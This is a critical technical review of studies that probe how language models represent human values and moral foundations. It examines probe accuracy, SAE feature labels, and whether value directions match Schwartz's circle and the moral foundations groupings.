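The event texts are the best test. GPT-4o wrote some of them, with instructions to make the link to the value ambiguous, and the others came from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. The matching probe had the highest average in all 60 comparisons, one for each of ten values in six models. This is good evidence that the probes transfer from explanations to events.

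The researchers produced the reasoning about decisions by asking each model to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value". A model that follows this instruction will often name the values involved, so the reasoning is a weaker test than it looks. This may be why the matching probe's score falls on accounts of events and recovers on the reasoning.

All of these figures are averages over collections of texts, so they don't give a probe's accuracy on a single story. A probe can also score higher than every other probe on texts about its own value and still be a poor detector. In Qwen3-4B, event texts about integrity raised the scores of nearly all the probes. The equality probe averaged 0.23 on them and only 0.21 on texts about equality, and the probes for discipline, curiosity, courage and rest also scored higher on integrity texts than on their own. Someone who searched for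 stories about equality with the equality probe alone would find many stories about integrity.

As an outside check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the event texts for each value, and report that the ratings agreed closely with the probes. This makes it more likely that the texts are about the values they are labelled with, but the raters and the probes could both be responding to the same words.

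### From vignettes to Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues tested their foundation directions on text that people had written for other purposes. They used the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which contains about 61,000 posts labelled by human annotators, and kept posts with a single label that annotators were confident about. They recorded the activation at the last token of each post and projected it onto the foundation directions, which they had made from vignettes without using the Reddit labels.

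The Wasserstein distance between two groups of posts is the smallest average amount by which one group's projections would have to move to match the distribution of the other's. For example, suppose three loyalty posts have projections of 1, 2 and 6, and three posts with no moral content have projections of 0, 2 and 4. Pairing them in order from lowest to highest gives gaps of 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is their average, 1.

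Activations tend to grow in later layers, which inflates the distance even if the groups are no easier to tell apart. Yu and colleagues therefore divide it by the typical spread within the groups:

$$\widetilde{W}_1=\frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

In the example, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.35, so the standardized distance is 0.43. Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by that standard deviation, is also 0.43. The AUC is the probability that a random post from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.61, compared with 0.5 for chance.

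Across seven base models and five foundations, the standardized distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, with the largest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. Every AUC was above 0.55 and every Cohen's d was above 0.15. Authority was the easiest foundation to recognise, with a median distance of 0.39, and loyalty was the hardest, with a median of 0.24.

The two groups overlap a great deal at these distances. If both have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, about 94% of the area under the two curves overlaps at a distance of 0.16, and about 72% at 0.71. With equal numbers of posts in each group, the best possible cut-off would classify about 53% of posts correctly in the weakest case and 64% in the strongest, compared with 50% for guessing.

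The directions detect a real but weak signal in ordinary writing. Yu and colleagues report that all 35 results are statistically significant, but a large enough sample makes even a tiny difference significant. They describe the foundations as "highly separable", which is too strong for these figures.

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because each comes from the layer where the two groups of posts were furthest apart. The choice of layer matters a lot in some models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than the comparison posts in 33% of layers on average, the opposite of the expected result. Without labelled posts to check against, a researcher would have trouble knowing which layers to trust.

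The moral foundation directions come from comparing moral violations with breaches of social norms, so a loyalty direction could separate loyalty posts from non-moral ones just by detecting that something is morally wrong. The event texts in BACH-V are better evidence of what a direction recognises, because each probe there is compared with nine others.

### Why matched pairs give near-perfect accuracy

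Reblitz-Richardson reports much higher accuracy. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe for each of six foundations classified every held-out sentence correctly at its best layer, and the authority probe did so at all 16 layers. The lowest accuracy for any foundation at any layer was 87.5%.

The test sets have only 8 to 16 examples per foundation. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 16 examples extends down to about 79%. With 8 examples, it would extend down to about 63%. Reporting the best of 16 layers also biases the scores upward. But small samples are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since 79% is well above any accuracy the Reddit results suggest.

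Most of the difference probably comes from how varied the texts are. Reblitz-Richardson's neutral sentences closely match their moral counterparts, while Reddit posts differ in length, structure and topic. Suppose moral content raises a text's projection by 1, topic shifts it with a standard deviation of 3, and everything else shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shifts are normally distributed, a moral text will score higher than a random neutral text about 59% of the time and higher than a neutral text on the same topic about 92% of the time, although the direction is no better at detecting morality in the second case.

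This also helps to explain why Reblitz-Richardson's directions transfer so well to another kind of writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote short stories about moral dilemmas, each with a neutral twin. For every foundation, the moral story scored higher than its twin on the probe direction in over 95% of pairs. The stories differ from the plain statements used in training, but Claude wrote both, and comparing twins again removes most of the effect of topic.

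How the two studies read the activations may matter too. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the tokens in a sentence, while Yu and colleagues use only the last token, which may have little to do with the moral point in a rambling post.

Changing the source texts changes the directions considerably. Reblitz-Richardson made a second set for OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the original moral foundations vignettes, five per foundation, and compared it with directions made from the matched pairs by the same method. The cosine similarity between the two directions for each foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. All six similarities were positive, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just one dataset. But even 0.21 means an angle of about 78 degrees, so the two directions have little in common. Some of the difference is noise from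 using only five vignettes per direction.

Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the activations of moral sentences by similarity, without using the labels. The adjusted mutual information between these groups and the foundations peaked at 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The foundation of a sentence therefore accounts for very little of the variation between activations, which is consistent with the large overlap on Reddit.

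Near-perfect accuracy on matched pairs also doesn't show that a probe can tell one foundation from another. The care probe only has to separate sentences about care from neutral ones, and it could do this by responding to any moral content. To test this, researchers would also have to give the probe sentences about loyalty and authority, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten values.

### What the features under each foundation respond to

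A single direction gives one number per text without showing what produced it, but the sparse autoencoder features that Yu and colleagues matched to each foundation give some idea. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one care feature responds to graphic accounts of physical suffering, including a passage about maggots eating a rabbit alive. Other care features respond to the Holocaust, school shootings, online child abuse and pollution. Authority features respond to official guidelines, company hierarchies and management procedures. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separate care features respond to bullying and to empathy, and a fairness feature responds to business ethics.

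The paper's main example of this detail is the split between physical suffering and emotional distress, but the emotional distress half is in doubt. The text identifies it with feature 90260 at layer 19, which the paper's table assigns to authority and describes as responding to organisational management. This may be a misprint, since the table does include a care feature for traumatic tragedies and collective suffering, which is close to emotional distress.

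The researchers used GPT-5.1 to label the features and told it to describe each pattern neutrally first, then assign a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Three psychology experts and two computer science students reviewed the features it had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of the labels. The researchers left out descriptions that mentioned things not in the passages.

Some labels that passed this check still overstate the features' moral content. One "authority" feature responds to the word "assistant" in job titles such as "assistant professor". One "fairness" feature responds to the strength of evidence in medical studies, and the sample passage for a "sanctity" feature is about drug metabolism. These features are the closest available to the foundation directions, but they don't necessarily represent moral content. The reviewers also saw only the passages that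 activated a feature most strongly, which are weak evidence of what it does in ordinary text.

GPT-5.1 did not identify any loyalty features with high confidence. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of their sample of web documents, which is plausible, but their directions also detected loyalty less well than any other foundation on Reddit.

### Topic words and unused information

A probe for care might just be responding to words like "hurt" and "hospital". One way to check is to compare it, on the same test, with a keyword baseline that scores each text by counting words from a list for each foundation. A stronger baseline would be a classifier trained on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) from a small separate model. If either baseline did about as well as the probe, the probe's success would not show that the larger model represents values in any deeper way.

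The controls in these studies address other problems. Yu and colleagues checked that their vignettes have similar lengths, averaging 12 to 15 words in every category, and that the moral ones are not all more negative in tone than the social norm ones. They also describe comparing SAE features with a dictionary of moral words. A close match would make the labels more believable, but it would be just as likely if the features only tracked vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson matched topics within each pair, which is the most direct of the three controls, but moral sentences are also more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the probes may be detecting emotion but did not run the control that would settle this.

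Several results suggest that recognition depends heavily on vocabulary. The authority probe in OLMo-2 1B is already perfect at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the meanings of words. Averaging the activations over a sentence at that layer gives something close to a list of its words. In BACH-V, every training sentence about a value had to contain the value's name. Satiety, which has an obvious vocabulary of food and hunger, had the largest lead on event texts in five of the six models. This could also be because satiety is so unlike the other values, most of which concern how people treat one another.

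Comparing a model with human brain data would require the same keyword baseline, because people's brains respond to vocabulary too. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Behnam Karami, Fatemeh Zandi and Javad Hatami, who found that linear probes can read moral foundations from a model's activations, particularly in the middle layers. According to the preprint's title, the model's moral representations also align with human neural data.

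A probe can accurately detect a value in a model's activations without showing that the model uses that information. Suppose a user asks a model to correct the spelling in a letter about a friend's betrayal. A loyalty probe may well give the letter a high score, although loyalty is irrelevant to the spelling. Even if the user asks whether to forgive the friend, the model could answer without using the information the probe detects. Steering can test whether the model uses it, and Zhang and colleagues also steered the models with their probe directions.

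## Whether value directions form Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, and it predicts that the direction for tradition, for example, should be close to the one for conformity and roughly opposite the one for self-direction. A model could recognise all of his values in text even if it stored them in no particular arrangement. Abootorabi et al. and Han et al. report that value directions partly match the circle, while Jin et al. found that one model stores some conflicting values in similar directions.

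### Turning the circle into numbers

Abootorabi and colleagues place their 20 values at equal distances around the circle, so each step from one value to the next is 18 degrees. For two values $k$ steps apart, they predict a cosine of

$$T_k=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

The cosine should be 0.95 between neighbouring values, 0 between values five steps apart, and -1 between values ten steps apart, which are on opposite sides of the circle.

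The researchers centre the 20 measured directions, scale each to length 1 and compute the cosines of all 190 pairs. They compare these cosines with the predicted ones mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the pairs come in the predicted order from most to least similar. They also report the linear correlation, which measures how closely the cosines rise in proportion to the predicted ones.

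The researchers take the directions from the layer where value-aligned and neutral answers are easiest to tell apart. For difference in means in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, this was layer 15. This criterion does not depend on how well the directions fit the circle.

The correlation can be high even when the cosines are far from 0.95 for neighbours and -1 for opposites. Suppose 30% of each direction's squared length lies in one plane, where the values form a perfect circle, and the rest is unrelated from value to value. Neighbours would have a cosine of about 0.29 and opposites about -0.30, but the linear correlation would still be 1. The test therefore measures whether the values are in the right order, but is a poor measure of how much of each direction lies in the circle's plane.

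The equal spacing is a weak point, since Schwartz's theory fixes only the order of the values. The list divides universalism into four values, which take up 72 degrees of the circle. As a result, the caring part of benevolence is five steps from the thought part of self-direction, and the predicted cosine is 0. If universalism were a single value, the two would be two steps apart on a circle of 17 values, with a predicted cosine of 0.74. Rank correlation doesn't solve this, because the subdivisions also change which pairs count as close.

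### How well the directions fit

Sparse Activation Steering (SAS), which compares sparse autoencoder features, comes closest to the circle in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Difference in means, called contrastive activation addition (CAA) in the study, scores 0.46. The table also includes results for directions that Abootorabi and colleagues re-extracted from other texts.

| Source of the directions | Main test | New examples | Paraphrased texts | More single-label texts |
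|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 0.05 | -0.07 | 0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.08 | -0.04 | 0.07 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | -0.09 | -0.06 | 0.06 |

The three methods that optimise for an output (BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer) show no reliable evidence of the circle. Their p-values in the main test range from 0.10 to 0.72. A correlation of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.10 would by itself be weak evidence that there is no relationship, but all three methods have negative correlations on the paraphrased texts, so the small positive correlations are probably noise.

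The other four methods keep positive scores throughout. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the same difference in means that CAA uses, so the four results are not independent confirmations. But neither a new sample of 200 examples per value nor paraphrasing changes the result for difference in means much, so the order doesn't depend on particular sentences or wording.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar. Difference in means scores 0.50, SAS 0.42, raw activations 0.24 and OPT -0.05. The study's comparison of models lists 0.37 for difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B, and the study doesn't explain why this differs from the 0.50 in its comparison of methods. The gap is about as large as some of the differences between models that the study discusses.

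For SAS, the linear correlation is also 0.51, so the predicted cosines account for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured ones. If the measured cosines are normally distributed around the trend, about one in five pairs of values from exactly opposite sides of the circle would have more similar directions than the average pair.

The contrast between compatible and conflicting values is also weaker than on a perfect circle. Abootorabi and colleagues measure it as the average cosine for closely related pairs minus the average for pairs in opposing higher-order groups. The difference is 0.40 for SAS, compared with more than 1 on an evenly spaced circle. They note that people don't fit a perfect circle either, but they don't report how human questionnaire data score on the same test, which would be a useful comparison.

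The raw activations are harder to interpret. Abootorabi and colleagues average the last-token activations from multiple-choice prompts whose target is the value-aligned answer, without subtracting anything for the neutral answers. The result correlates with the circle at 0.22, but related and opposing pairs differ by only 0.0009, so the cosines must be nearly identical from pair to pair. This is typical of uncentred activations, whose cosines are almost all close to 1. The study describes the same measurements for raw activations as for steering directions, so it is only a guess that the researchers skipped the centring here. If they did, 0.22 and 0.51 are not quite comparable.

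### Could it be luck?

The published p-value for SAS is about $10^{-13}$. It comes from a standard test that treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. They aren't independent, because there are only 20 directions and each one appears in 19 pairs. If the humility direction were estimated poorly, all 19 of its cosines would be wrong.

A label-permutation test accounts for this. The researcher keeps the measured cosines but shuffles the names of the 20 values, recalculates the correlation with the circle, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit the circle at least as well as the real names do.

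Abootorabi and colleagues don't report a permutation test, but we can estimate its result. On an evenly spaced circle, every value has the same set of 19 predicted cosines. For such predictions, shuffling the value names gives correlations that average 0, with a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt{170}$, or 0.077. The standard test assumes about 0.073. The result for SAS is more than six standard deviations from 0 by either figure, so although the exact p-value may be wrong, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

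Shuffled names are a weak comparison, though, because an arrangement can beat them without being a circle. The list divides universalism into four values and five other original values into two each, which makes 11 pairs of values that share a name, all at most three steps apart on the circle.

If these 11 pairs were very similar and all the other pairs were equally dissimilar, tradition would be no closer to conformity than to stimulation, so there would be no circle. The correlation with the predicted cosines would still be about 0.35.

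Real cosines are noisy, which would lower this figure, so the subdivisions probably explain only part of the 0.51, though it could be a good part. Abootorabi and colleagues also correlate the cosines with a hierarchy that classes pairs as closely related, in the same higher-order group, unrelated or opposed. SAS scores 0.39 on this measure, but high cosines in the same 11 pairs raise this score too. Leaving those pairs out would be an easy way to see how much of the circle remains.

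### Shared texts and similar meanings

The directions may also resemble each other because arguments with several labels contribute to more than one direction. On average, each argument in the Touché collection supplied about 2.7 examples. If two directions were each an average of 200 unrelated differences and shared 80 of them, the overlap alone would give the directions a cosine of about 0.4.

This kind of overlap could easily follow Schwartz's circle. An argument for protecting refugees is likely to be labelled with both universalism and benevolence, which are neighbours on it, and unlikely to be labelled with power. A circle among the value directions would then mostly reflect which labels people use together, with little contribution from the model.

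On the subset in which about half the examples have a single label, the score for SAS falls from 0.51 to 0.31 and the score for difference in means falls from 0.46 to 0.32. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the score for the raw activations also falls, from 0.22 to 0.12, and suggest that the new mix of texts is partly responsible. But the raw activations come from the same arguments, so shared labels would raise their score too, and removing some of those labels would lower it. An effect of shared labels therefore explains the fall at least as well as the new mix of texts does, although the remaining scores are well above zero.

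A more direct check would be to see whether the circle predicts the cosines better than a table of how often each pair of labels occurs together. Yeste and Rosso (2026) use this control in a related task in *Beyond Independent Labels*. They train a classifier to detect the 19 refined values in sentences and test whether information about Schwartz's circle improves its predictions. They compare the true circle with one in random order and with distances based on which labels occur together.

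One experiment penalised the classifier during training for predicting values far from the correct one. The measure of distant errors fell from 0.134 to 0.131 with the true circle, and further, to 0.127, with the random circle. Without the random circle for comparison, the small improvement with the true circle might have looked like evidence for Schwartz's order.

In another experiment, Yeste and Rosso adjusted the finished classifier's predictions so that neighbouring values appeared together more often and opposite values less often. Only the true circle made the predictions noticeably more consistent with Schwartz's theory. But they measured consistency using Schwartz's own distances, which favoured a method based on those distances. They did not examine directions inside a model in either experiment, but both controls would be easy to apply to such directions.

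Even if every text had a single label, neighbouring values might be close just because they mean similar things. Texts about tolerance and equality use related ideas, so any system that represents meaning will put them near each other. To test this, researchers could compute directions in the same way from a small text-embedding model's representations of the same texts, and compare them with the circle. If these directions also scored around 0.5, we would learn little from the larger model's directions beyond what the texts mean. Abootorabi and colleagues report no such baseline. Paraphrasing the texts doesn't replace this baseline, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

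Similar meaning explains why neighbouring values are close, but it gives no obvious reason for opposites to be further apart than unrelated values. Obedience, for example, has more subject matter in common with independence than with pleasure. A correlation restricted to pairs at least five steps apart would therefore be a better test of conflict between values. The study's correlations combine all 190 pairs, so the compatible values could be responsible for most of the fit.

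### Ten values on a plane

Han and colleagues use Schwartz's ten original values, which avoids the problem of subdivisions. For each value, they take the axis shared by its intrinsic and prompted vectors. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plot the ten axes on the first two components.

At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these two components account for 72.5% of the variation among the axes. Ten perpendicular axes would give only 22%, so the model's axes lie much closer to a plane. Values from the same higher-order group also tend to cluster on the plot.

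Han and colleagues use Procrustes analysis to measure how closely their value axes match Schwartz's circle. This method shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points to bring it as close as possible to another. It gives an $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. They run the fit once with the four higher-order values and once with all ten values, and compare the results with those from random directions and shuffled labels.

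| Model and level | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four groups | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, four groups | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four groups | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Han and colleagues are too generous in calling the fit of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups strong, because four points are easy to fit to a square when we can move, turn, flip and resize them. Four random points on a plane reach an average $R^2$ of 0.5, close to the score for random directions. The shared axes do better than both baselines in all three models, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap with those for random directions, slightly for Qwen2.5-7B and largely for the other two. For Llama-3.1-8B,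 the intervals run from 0.50 to 0.83 for the shared axes and from 0.39 to 0.68 for random directions.

The ten-value test of the circle is more demanding, and its result is weak. The axes score clearly higher than random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other two models, the scores are almost the same and the intervals overlap again.

Shuffled labels are easier to beat, and the shared axes beat them in all three models. It is unclear which baseline to trust. Ten random points would average an $R^2$ of 1/6, or 0.17, which matches the shuffled labels. The random directions score higher, and Han and colleagues don't explain why. The results suggest that between one and three of the models have some of Schwartz's order at the level of ten values, depending on the baseline.

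Han and colleagues also plot the ten contrast axes for comparison. These don't form a circle, and the first two components explain noticeably less of their variation. So plotting ten directions from these data doesn't automatically produce a circle. But the contrast axes largely reflect a general tendency to follow instructions, so a circle of values would be surprising there.

This study also has a version of the shared-text problem, because one answer can express several values and contribute to several directions. For example, requests for holiday plans may well produce answers that express both hedonism and stimulation, which would make those two directions more similar. The clusters could therefore partly reflect what people ask chatbots about.

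### Conflicting values with similar directions

Jin and colleagues plot a heatmap of cosines between the ten value directions at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat. Directions tend to be similar within the same higher-order group, and also among five values that Schwartz associates with personal growth and self-expansion. But the directions for some conflicting values, including security and self-direction, are also similar. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has some understanding of how values relate but doesn't reproduce the human system.

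This is surprising because their security direction comes from comparing security with its opposite, which should, if anything, push security and self-direction apart.

One possible explanation is that all ten directions share a component. GPT-4o's original texts might describe more deliberate or admirable behaviour than the reversed versions, whatever the value. Every direction would then point partly towards that behaviour. The centring used by Abootorabi and colleagues would remove such a component. Jin and colleagues describe their heatmap as plain cosine similarities between the value vectors and mention no centring.

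Subtracting the average from a set of value directions can greatly change the cosines between them. Suppose the security direction is (4, 1) and the self-direction direction is (4, -1). Their cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88, because both have the same large first number. Their average is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of -1.

Centring two different vectors on their own average always gives a cosine of -1, because they lie on opposite sides of that average, so we learn nothing from the result. With more vectors, the result depends on the rest of the set. If the average of all ten value directions were (3, 0) instead of (4, 0), centring would turn (4, 1) and (4, -1) into (1, 1) and (1, -1), which have a cosine of 0. If the average were (2, 0), the cosine would be 0.6. Centring twenty vectors forces their average cosine slightly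 below zero, but any particular pair can still be similar.

So centring could explain why security and self-direction have a high cosine in one study while opposites tend to have low cosines in the other. It is less able to explain an incorrect order. If every direction contains the same amount of the shared component, and the remaining parts are equally long, centring lowers all the cosines but leaves their ranking unchanged. Under these conditions, if security were closer to self-direction than to conformity in the original heatmap, it would still be closer after centring. Jin and colleagues name security and self-direction as a similar pair but don't discuss how it ranks among the other pairs.

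The studies may not disagree. Jin and colleagues describe individual pairs of values, and with a correlation of 0.51, we should expect some opposite values to have similar directions. They also use probe weights instead of a difference in means, and an older, instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning lowers the fit in the one model that Abootorabi and colleagues test with and without it. Centring the ten ConVA directions and correlating them with the circle would show how much of the difference is due to centring. This would not take much work, because Jin and colleagues have published their code and data.

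### Circles in model answers

Researchers can also look for Schwartz's structure in what models write. This approach is closer to the human studies because it compares many respondents, whereas the tests on directions need only one model.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create 693 respondents by combining 33 models with 21 prompts that steer them towards particular values. They derive their list of values from a large collection of model-written text instead of starting from Schwartz's list. Language models extract statements of opinion from the text, name the values behind them and remove near-duplicates. Another model then scores how strongly each respondent's free-form answers support the remaining values. PCA groups values whose scores rise and fall together across the respondents.

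The result is five factors, which Ye and colleagues call social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that these factors describe language models better than Schwartz's values do and are more useful for predicting how safe a model is. Risk-taking resembles stimulation, and rule-following resembles conformity, which Schwartz places on the other side of the circle. Rationality has no obvious counterpart among his ten values. Finding five factors neither confirms nor refutes Schwartz's order, because a list of factors, unlike a circle, doesn't specify which ones should be neighbours or opposites.

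The prompts make any structure in the answers hard to interpret. If a prompt tells a model to value tradition and the model also favors obedience, it may only be reproducing the pattern that traditional people often care about obedience. Repeating this with 21 prompts would produce correlations between values even if the model had no stable priorities. This is a realistic concern, since Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rozen and colleagues for the claim that language models lack consistent values.

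Finding Schwartz's circle in a model's answers wouldn't show that its value directions form one. A model playing a traditional character could rate stimulation very low even if its directions for tradition and stimulation were at right angles. The model can draw on everything it has learned about traditional people when it answers, while the cosine between the two directions compares only two vectors at one layer.

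## How moral foundation directions relate to one another

Moral Foundations Theory gives researchers less to test than Schwartz's circle does, because it only sorts the foundations into two groups, individualizing (such as care and fairness) and binding (such as loyalty, authority and sanctity). Researchers can ask whether a model has a separate direction for each foundation or a single direction for moral content in general, and whether the directions for the individualizing foundations lie apart from those for the binding ones.

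### One moral direction or several

Reblitz-Richardson finds that the directions for different moral foundations are partly similar, and calls this integration. Their cosines should be close to 1 if a model only detects that a text is about morality, and close to 0 if it treats the foundations as unrelated topics. At the eighth of 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B, the 15 pairs of foundations have an average cosine of 0.262. The average stays between 0.23 and 0.27 in all the layers where the directions are reasonably stable. The range is 0.19 to 0.24 in the larger OLMo-2 7B, and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE, which sends each token through 8 of 64 subnetworks in a layer.

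We would see an average cosine of 0.26 if 26% of each direction's squared length lay along one common moral direction and the other 74% had nothing in common across foundations. Some of that 74% is probably noise, because each direction comes from only 32 pairs of sentences, and errors that are unrelated from one foundation to the next make the directions look more separate than they are. Difference in means also gives a higher average than probe weights. So the foundations share a component, but its size is uncertain.

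Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions have five "effective dimensions" at every layer, meaning that it takes five principal components to account for at least 90% of the variation among them. This result is almost automatic. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average direction, which leaves six vectors that add up to zero and so span at most five dimensions. Six random directions would also need all five, because each component would account for about 20% of the variation and four would reach only about 80%.

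The evidence against a single moral direction comes entirely from the cosines. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the ceiling on dimensions but maintains that the result at least rules out a single direction. But the same result would appear even if the six directions were almost identical, with cosines of 0.99, and differed only by small unrelated amounts. Subtracting the average would remove nearly everything they share, and the small differences left over would still need five dimensions.

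### Why the neutral texts matter so much

Directions can easily have positive cosines just because they were computed with the same neutral sentences. For Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts, such as sentiment, topic and tense, the average cosine was 0.013 with matched neutral sentences and 0.53 when the concepts shared one neutral pool.

A little algebra explains most of the jump. Let $a_i$ be the average activation for texts about concept $i$, and $b$ the average for the shared neutral pool, both measured from the average for ordinary text. With difference in means, the directions are $a_i-b$ and $a_j-b$. If the concepts and the pool are all unrelated, so that these vectors are perpendicular, and all of them have the same length, then

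$$\cos(a_i-b,\;a_j-b)=\frac{\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting the same vector from two unrelated concepts gives them a cosine of 0.5. The measured 0.53 is close to this, but the agreement may be partly luck because those directions are probe weights. With matched sentences, the researcher subtracts a different vector from each concept, so the shared component disappears.

The foundations had their own matched sentences, so a shared pool can't explain their 0.26. Sampling error can't explain it either, because when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentence pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between moral and non-moral concepts was 0.20 to 0.24.

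A follow-up check on published moral foundations vignettes is less convincing. The average cosine in OLMo-2 7B ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 across layers. A likely cause is that the check compared all six foundations with a single neutral baseline, since the same setup gave unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.53. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the result to having only five vignettes per foundation, but unrelated noise in small samples normally lowers cosines.

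The comparison with non-moral concepts also doesn't show that morality is unusual in having a shared component. The six foundations all belong to one subject, whereas tense has little to do with topic or formality. Directions for six kinds of illness, each with its own matched neutral sentences, might well share a component too. The 0.013 shows only that the method doesn't create a shared component when the concepts are unrelated.

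### The shared part could be emotion

The foundations' shared component could be emotional charge. "Dana repeated her friend's secret to get his job" is about disloyalty, but it is also more upsetting than "Dana repeated her friend's directions to get to his house". Reblitz-Richardson proposes, but did not run, a control that pairs emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones.

Such sentences would give a direction for emotional charge, which a researcher could remove from each foundation direction. If the average cosine then fell from 0.26 to about zero, the shared component would be emotion. The sentiment direction in the non-moral set is unrelated to tense and topic, but that doesn't rule this out, because it could still be close to care and loyalty. Measuring its cosines with those two directions would be an easy first step.

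Emotion directions can be built in models of this kind. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built one for each of seven open models, including OLMo-2-32B, a larger model from the same family. They used 448 short passages expressing states such as contentment or dread, and 96 neutral passages. Steering the models further toward the positive end of this direction made their writing more positive. However, the method subtracts the average for negative passages from the average for positive ones, which largely cancels what the two kinds have in common, including emotional charge. Controlling for emotional charge would require comparing both kinds with neutral text.

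Yu and colleagues' vignettes have a related problem. The moral vignettes vary more in tone than the social norm ones, though they are not uniformly negative. On VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text's words from -1 to 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.31 within each foundation, compared with 0.13 for social norms. The averages are all fairly close to zero, between -0.19 and 0.21, so the wider spread suggests that the moral vignettes use more emotional words, some positive and some negative.

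### Individualizing and binding groups

Researchers can test the grouping by taking the average cosine for pairs in the same group and subtracting the average for pairs from different groups. The three relevant studies use different lists of foundations, and one measures distances between texts instead of angles.

| Study | Individualizing | Binding | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
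| Reblitz-Richardson | care, fairness, liberty | loyalty, authority, sanctity | cosines in OLMo models | separation of about 0 in OLMo-2 1B |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | care, equality | proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | cosines in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | separation of 0.04 to 0.10 for methods based on activation differences |
| Yu and colleagues | care, fairness | loyalty, authority, sanctity | distances between labelled Reddit posts in 14 models | fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 models |

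Abootorabi and colleagues get a separation of 0.097 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.104 in Llama-3.1-8B with difference in means. Vectors optimised for an answer score between -0.03 and 0.03, and raw activations score about 0.001. The methods differed in the same way for Schwartz's values. But six of the seven within-group pairs are among the four binding foundations, so the score mostly measures whether those four resemble one another. It could be positive even if care and equality, the seventh pair, were unrelated.

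In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's separation stays between -0.014 and 0.007. These values seem to contradict the positive result, but they depend heavily on liberty, which is in neither the original five foundations nor the revised six. At the eighth layer, the liberty direction is closest to those for authority and loyalty (both 0.32), which makes sense because sentences about oppression are usually about someone in power.

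Leaving liberty out changes the result. In the published cosines for the eighth layer, the four pairs within groups (care with fairness, and the three binding pairs) average 0.283, while the six pairs from different groups average 0.241. This separation of 0.04 compares with 0.03 at the first layer and 0.07 at the last. These figures are close to those of Abootorabi and colleagues, though the scales may not match exactly, since centring the directions would increase the separation. Even so, the two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions suggest.

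Reblitz-Richardson instead emphasises that hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest directions or groups of directions, puts care and sanctity in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The paper's proposed explanation is that both foundations protect something vulnerable, whether a person or a sacred thing. But they may end up together simply because both are far from everything else. Their cosine is below average at all three layers with published figures (0.23 at the eighth layer, for example, against an average of 0.26), and neither is the other's nearest neighbour at any of these layers.

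Yu and colleagues report distances in their appendix that fit this explanation. For each pair of foundations, they project Reddit posts onto a direction that contrasts the two and measure the standardized distance between the two sets. Sanctity is isolated in 12 of the 14 models, while loyalty and authority are close together in all of them, 0.06 to 0.27 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority are 0.82 apart, and loyalty and authority only 0.07. If the projections are bell-shaped with equal spread, the best cut-off would correctly sort about 66% of posts between sanctity and authority, but only 51% between loyalty and authority.

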